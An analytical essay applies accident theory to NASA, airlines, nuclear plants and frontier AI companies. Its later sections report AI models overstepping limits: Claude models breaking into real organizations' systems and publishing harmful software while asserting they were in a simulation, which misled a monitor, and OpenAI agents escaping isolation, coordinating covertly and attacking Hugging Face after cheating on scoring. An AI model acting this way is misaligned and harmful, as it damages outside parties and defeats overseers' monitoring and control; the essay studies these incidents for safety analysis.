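A second, very similar disaster happened in February 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth. A large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing at about 500 miles an hour. Foam had hit the shuttle on every earlier mission. Engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers refused. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) found the same historical, economic and organizational causes as in 1986, although different people held the jobs. She had predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her book on *Challenger*.

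The *Columbia* accident is evidence against blaming a few reckless managers, but it is consistent with both theories. The people of 1986 had left by then, yet NASA still habitually accepted damage, its budgets were still tight, and its managers still had authority over the engineers.

Comparing flights would give better evidence. If NASA's managers accepted the same amount of damage equally often whether or not the program was behind schedule, habit would be the better explanation. Power and production pressure would explain more if the managers accepted damage more readily when they were late, and demanded more proof from engineers who wanted to delay than from those who wanted to launch. Private notes from before a launch could also show whether the managers believed what they told the engineers.

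The answer affects how to prevent accidents. An independent safety office with the authority to stop a launch might have saved *Challenger*, because by then the engineers were objecting. It would have done much less in the preceding years, as O-ring damage gradually became accepted, because the office would probably have accepted it too.

Sociologists have also taken up Perrow's broader complaint about culture. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) found that references to "safety culture" more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007. She argued that such talk hides conflicts of interest and differences in power, and often shifts responsibility to the workers with the least authority. This is a fair criticism of much management writing, but it applies less to Vaughan, whom Silbey lists among the sceptics.

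### Profits and accidents at airlines

Case studies can show how pressure might cause an accident, but not how much it raises the risk. To measure that, economists have compared many companies over many years. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modeled each airline's expected number of accidents in a year as its number of departures times an accident rate that could vary with the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue). Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can itself reduce profits. The model also accounted for the length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time.

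Airlines with higher profit margins had fewer accidents. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate, which for a typical airline in the 1980s would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. But the relationship became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so the pattern probably doesn't just reflect some managers being good at both making money and avoiding crashes.

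The effect seemed to come mainly from the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin went with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents and 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest carriers. She suggested that they could raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration supervised them more closely. She also found no increase in accident risk after the government deregulated the industry in 1978. Perrow listed deregulation among the sources of growing production pressure, so this result counts against at least a simple version of his argument.

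But low profit is only a rough measure of pressure. An airline can neglect maintenance because its managers want more profit or because it has run out of cash, and Rose could not distinguish between such explanations from the data.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University looked at financial targets instead. He studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its financial goal, as The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012) reports. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, the likelihood of an accident fell 7 percent for every 10 percent that an airline's performance was above or below its goal. A manager just short of a target can still reach it through small savings, while one far below it can't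 and one far above it doesn't need to. Madsen did not think that people consciously cut safety spending to reach a target, a view closer to Vaughan's than to Perrow's.

Rose's estimates imply that an airline whose profits have collapsed should be more dangerous than usual, while Madsen's imply that it should be safer. The two researchers used different periods, samples and measures, and their disagreement can't be resolved without putting both measures into one model.

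### Earnings targets and injuries

Madsen's pattern also appears outside aviation. Investors can punish a company for earning even slightly less than stock analysts forecast. EBay's share price once fell 22 percent after the company missed its forecast by a penny. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, combined such forecasts with injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from individual workplaces. The records covered 2002 to 2011, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of about 12 percent, or nearly five more injured workers per thousand.

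Among companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where employees produced more and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. Perrow described these same channels. But the comparison is still a correlation. Companies that missed their forecasts were presumably under pressure too, and they had fewer injuries, so injuries seem to depend on whether managers acted on the pressure.

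In their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel report that the relationship was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, someone could penalize the company for hurting its workers. This is the best statistical support for Perrow's emphasis on power, and for his proposal to make accidents expensive for the companies that cause them.

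Financial markets create scrutiny as well as pressure. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (*Management Science*) reports that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates. The difference was greater where unions or internal governance were weak, and managers discussed safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts took part. Analysts' forecasts can tempt managers to cut corners, but questions from analysts also make the results harder to hide. This scrutiny resembles the outside oversight Perrow had called for in risky systems, although he probably did not mean stock analysts.

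### Nuclear plants under competition

Perrow blamed privatization as well as deregulation, and American nuclear power offers an unusually direct test. After states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, because they had to sell power at market prices rather than the cost-based prices the utilities had been able to charge.

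In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared the change in safety at nuclear plants after they were sold with the change at unsold plants over the same period. The comparison was essential because safety was improving everywhere. NRC figures show that unplanned automatic shutdowns across the industry fell from over 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007. She found that malfunctions, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all declined at the sold plants relative to the rest. Other researchers had shown that the sold plants were producing much more electricity.

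Her explanation was that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so under market prices every day offline cost the owner a large profit. Production pressure then favored better maintenance.

The improvement itself is doubtful. Hausman described her estimates as noisy, and a 2011 version of her paper concluded more cautiously that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases increased. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. But they did not find the reduction in safety from the sales that a general warning about privatization would lead one to expect.

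Perrow has a partial answer. He wrote in the 1999 afterword that the problem was organizational and "not simply 'capitalism'", and his theory depends on who pays for a failure. A reactor's owner pays for an unplanned shutdown, but the law limits what the owner would pay for a catastrophe, and the public would bear the rest. Hausman made the same point about limited liability, and added that her result relied on a strong regulator that could close an unsafe plant. She also warned that the result might not hold for a plant about to close for good, because its owner would have little future profit to protect.

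Catastrophes are too rare for any of these studies to have detected a change in their risk, and 17 chemical releases without a catastrophe prove little for the same reason. If each of 50 sold reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, doubling that risk would lower the chance that all 50 went ten years without a meltdown only from about 95 to about 90 percent.

The researchers tested only the part of Perrow's claim that concerns frequent and mostly preventable failures. The evidence supports that part under some conditions. Commercial pressure is associated with more accidents at small airlines and at companies near a financial target, but the effect weakens or disappears where failures are costly to the company itself. How well these frequent failures indicate the risk of a catastrophe depends on the kind of failure. An injury from hurried lifting is a poor guide to the chance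 of an explosion, while an emergency shutdown of a reactor is a better guide to the chance of a serious accident. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that a shutdown raises that chance by putting extreme stress on the reactor's equipment.

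## Does it describe the companies building frontier AI?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are too few and too young for statistical work like Rose's study of the airlines, so people who apply accident theory to them have mostly argued by analogy. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) used the original half of Perrow's theory to argue that AI components make a system harder for its operators to understand, which should lead to more system accidents. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) look at the organizations instead and conclude that AI companies may drift toward disaster as NASA did, even if nobody in them is negligent or malicious.

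### The argument from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from earlier research. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is dangerous. Past success gives false assurance because people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. The ordinary division of labor keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. Regulators gradually become partners of the companies they oversee.

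The three cases are *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus and chose to modify an old design because that was faster and cheaper than developing a new one. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down using readings from a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where the companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

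All three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often the mechanisms lead to one, as the paper acknowledges. Perrow had the same complaint about accident investigations. Boeing and its regulator, for example, had worked together closely for decades with generally good results, so their closeness alone can't explain the 737 MAX crashes.

The paper's evidence about AI companies is thinner than its historical evidence. For the claim that the burden of proof has already shifted, it cites a 2014 book, a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of such races and a 2025 paper on cooperation between developers. Most of these are arguments about how competition can be expected to affect a company, not records of how one decided to release a model. The paper also cites safety researchers who resigned and said their employers put products first. Their testimony is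 relevant, but satisfied researchers had less reason to speak publicly.

Barkett and colleagues propose a good test but leave it to others to carry out. Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable, and revise them from time to time. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are normalizing deviance. In the second case, clauses that let a company adjust its precautions to the competition should also become more entrenched.

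### More training tasks than anyone could check

A more direct sign of production pressure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers train models partly on automatically scored practice tasks, called training environments. If a flaw in a task lets the model score well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, the training rewards the cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automatic checks flagged, and flaws began to appear faster than reviewers could handle them. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

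This closely matches the pattern Perrow described, in which output grows faster than the capacity to check it, so small faults build up. Anthropic's account documents the backlog. Competition plausibly drove the speed of the work, but that is only an inference.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that accident researchers can seldom run. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that its checks had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. It had not behaved as badly before the training. This suggests that faulty environments can cause dangerous behavior, but the experiment used a higher concentration of them than normal training does. When Anthropic reviewed its normal training mix, it found problems in a little over 10 percent of the environments.

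Anthropic evidently didn't always give in to production pressure. That review took place during a freeze. In April 2026, three months before it learned of any accident, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the process for checking them. In February it had thrown away three days of training on a new model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

### Component failures or system accidents?

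In four incidents in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic published its fullest account in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

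In Perrow's terms these were mainly component failure accidents. Anyone could have foreseen what might happen if a program with instructions to attack had an open connection, and a check beforehand would have found the fault. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The system was also not tightly coupled, since the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which was plenty of time to stop them if anyone had been watching.

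The model's own behavior is harder to classify. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The test designers' false statement about internet access probably made the real signs easier for the model to dismiss.

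Anthropic then ran one of its monitors, itself an AI model, on the record of this incident, and it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. The rate rose to about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, so the claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. The fault kept the safeguard from catching it, much as the indicator light at Three Mile Island hid the stuck valve. The monitor was not running during the actual test, so this interaction did not cause the accident, but it could contribute to a future one.

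OpenAI's accident in July 2026 comes closer to a system accident. The company was using many agents, which are copies of a model that act on their own, to test how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, with access to one internal service for installing software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to leave each other messages on that service and to reach the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and 700 that joined the attack.

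Several conditions combined in a way that would have been hard to predict. Of the 898 test problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed. The agents had very large amounts of computation to spend on them. Most already had the answers by cheating, but wrote that the scoring would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

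The agents also tightened the coupling. The designers had kept the runs apart, as air traffic control does with its sectors, so a failure in one run should have stayed there. Once the agents shared a message board, hundreds of them could use one agent's discovery within hours. OpenAI's test moved toward the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart without any person deciding to change it, whereas the *Torrey Canyon* moved there because its captain was in a hurry. Copies of one model also share whatever bad behavior its training has reinforced, so their failures are not independent and a second agent is a poor check on the first.

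Even so, OpenAI had chances to prevent the accident. In late May, one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software service. The staff who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests, and the agents soon built a new board. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training but had not extended this monitoring to the tests. It says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate how good they are, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with hindsight.

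The May warning resembles the memo about Davis-Besse that was still passing between departments when Three Mile Island melted down. To judge whether OpenAI should have acted on it, we would need to know how many other strange observations its staff had reported that spring. But the missing monitors are enough to classify the accident. Under Perrow's later definition, a normal accident happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe, so OpenAI's accident was a preventable one, although its system was complex enough to produce a normal accident.

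### Companies as their own investigators

Perrow expected investigators with a stake in the outcome to find causes that let the company carry on as before. Anthropic's first verdict, published in July, fits this expectation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means the software around the model. This verdict placed most of the fault in a test environment that a contractor had built, and less in the models that Anthropic sells, although the company accepted responsibility for the fixes.

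By September, however, Anthropic had changed its mind. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. A company that cared only about its image would be unlikely to publish this, so Perrow's claim does not hold in its simplest form.

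Outsiders seem to have helped, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out, and Claude may miss the same things as the monitor that Mythos 5 misled. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring.

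The companies also decide how much outsiders can examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to cover only July 7 to 13. This left out the warning in May and the days after the break-in when OpenAI had not yet noticed it, the periods that would reveal most about the organization. According to OpenAI (2026), the company investigated those periods itself, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report did not include the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

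Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic. In its review of a risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. But METR has no equivalent of the trials in the ship collisions Tasca studied, and cannot force a company to hand over evidence.

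### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details.

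*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak, Wang and Balesni give different accounts of what the company told them. Korbak said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang said it was her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and say that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while they worked on it.

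Outsiders cannot tell from this whether OpenAI punished dissent or enforced a reasonable rule. A company has good reasons to protect confidential information, and the three cases may differ. It would help to know whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by employees whose work did not threaten its schedule.

Part of Perrow's point about power holds whatever the motive was. OpenAI could remove the person through whom outside investigators got technical information, and it did not have to explain itself publicly. Even the most junior sailor on the aircraft carriers Rochlin studied was better protected than that when halting flights. According to the letter, former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. The people who wrote it have a stake in the dispute, but employees can become more careful about whom they talk to without knowing why the three lost their jobs.

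### Who is exposed and who gains

The worst accident people fear from the AI industry is humanity losing control of AI. The leaders of AI companies, unlike chemical executives, could not escape such an accident, so one might expect them to be as careful as Perrow thought the airlines were.

Company leaders have much less reason to be careful alone. Suppose several competing companies together create a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and the chance would fall to 9 percent if one of them quit. That company's leader would give up all the expected profit and influence to lower the risk of death by one percentage point. If all the companies stopped together, the same sacrifice would remove the whole 10 percent. A leader who considers rivals less careful may even believe quitting would make the world more dangerous.

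Leaders who share the risk therefore have a reason to support limits on every company, even if they keep racing while there are none. This fits Anthropic, which has said it wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible, and which continues to build frontier models.

Smaller accidents mainly endanger other people. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could probably have avoided any consequences by saying nothing. OpenAI's accident, however, cost it millions, according to Forlini (2026) in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*. OpenAI also lost research time, which gives it an incentive like that of Hausman's reactor owners.

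### Can the companies slow down?

After the accident, OpenAI paused one form of training on the models it intended to release and moved staff to security and safety. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic had already reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. A theory in which production always comes first would not predict these expensive decisions.

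By November, many OpenAI and Anthropic employees doubted that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could ever be released safely, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

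A company that holds back a model gives up revenue, but the model can still be dangerous. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release led the attack on Hugging Face. A company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so it may benefit from the model before customers can use it. Pausing the training or use of the most powerful models would be stronger evidence against Perrow than delaying a release.

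The US government has also begun to intervene. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary testing and stated that it did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights). That month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under government pressure, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

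So someone outside the companies can now overrule them, which Perrow thought necessary when the public cannot control a risk. But he wanted many independent organizations with access to the evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary, based on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The administration reportedly completed its testing framework in August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Controls on release would also not have affected OpenAI's internal model.

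Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats urged OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause in place until independent oversight exists. Their letter is not binding, and if OpenAI paused alone, its rivals could use the time to catch up.

A joint pause would avoid that problem, and many people inside the companies want more coordination. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Anthropic has said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination. It has also said that pacing the whole field requires government and industry to work together. If so, the companies cannot relieve the pressure on one another on their own.
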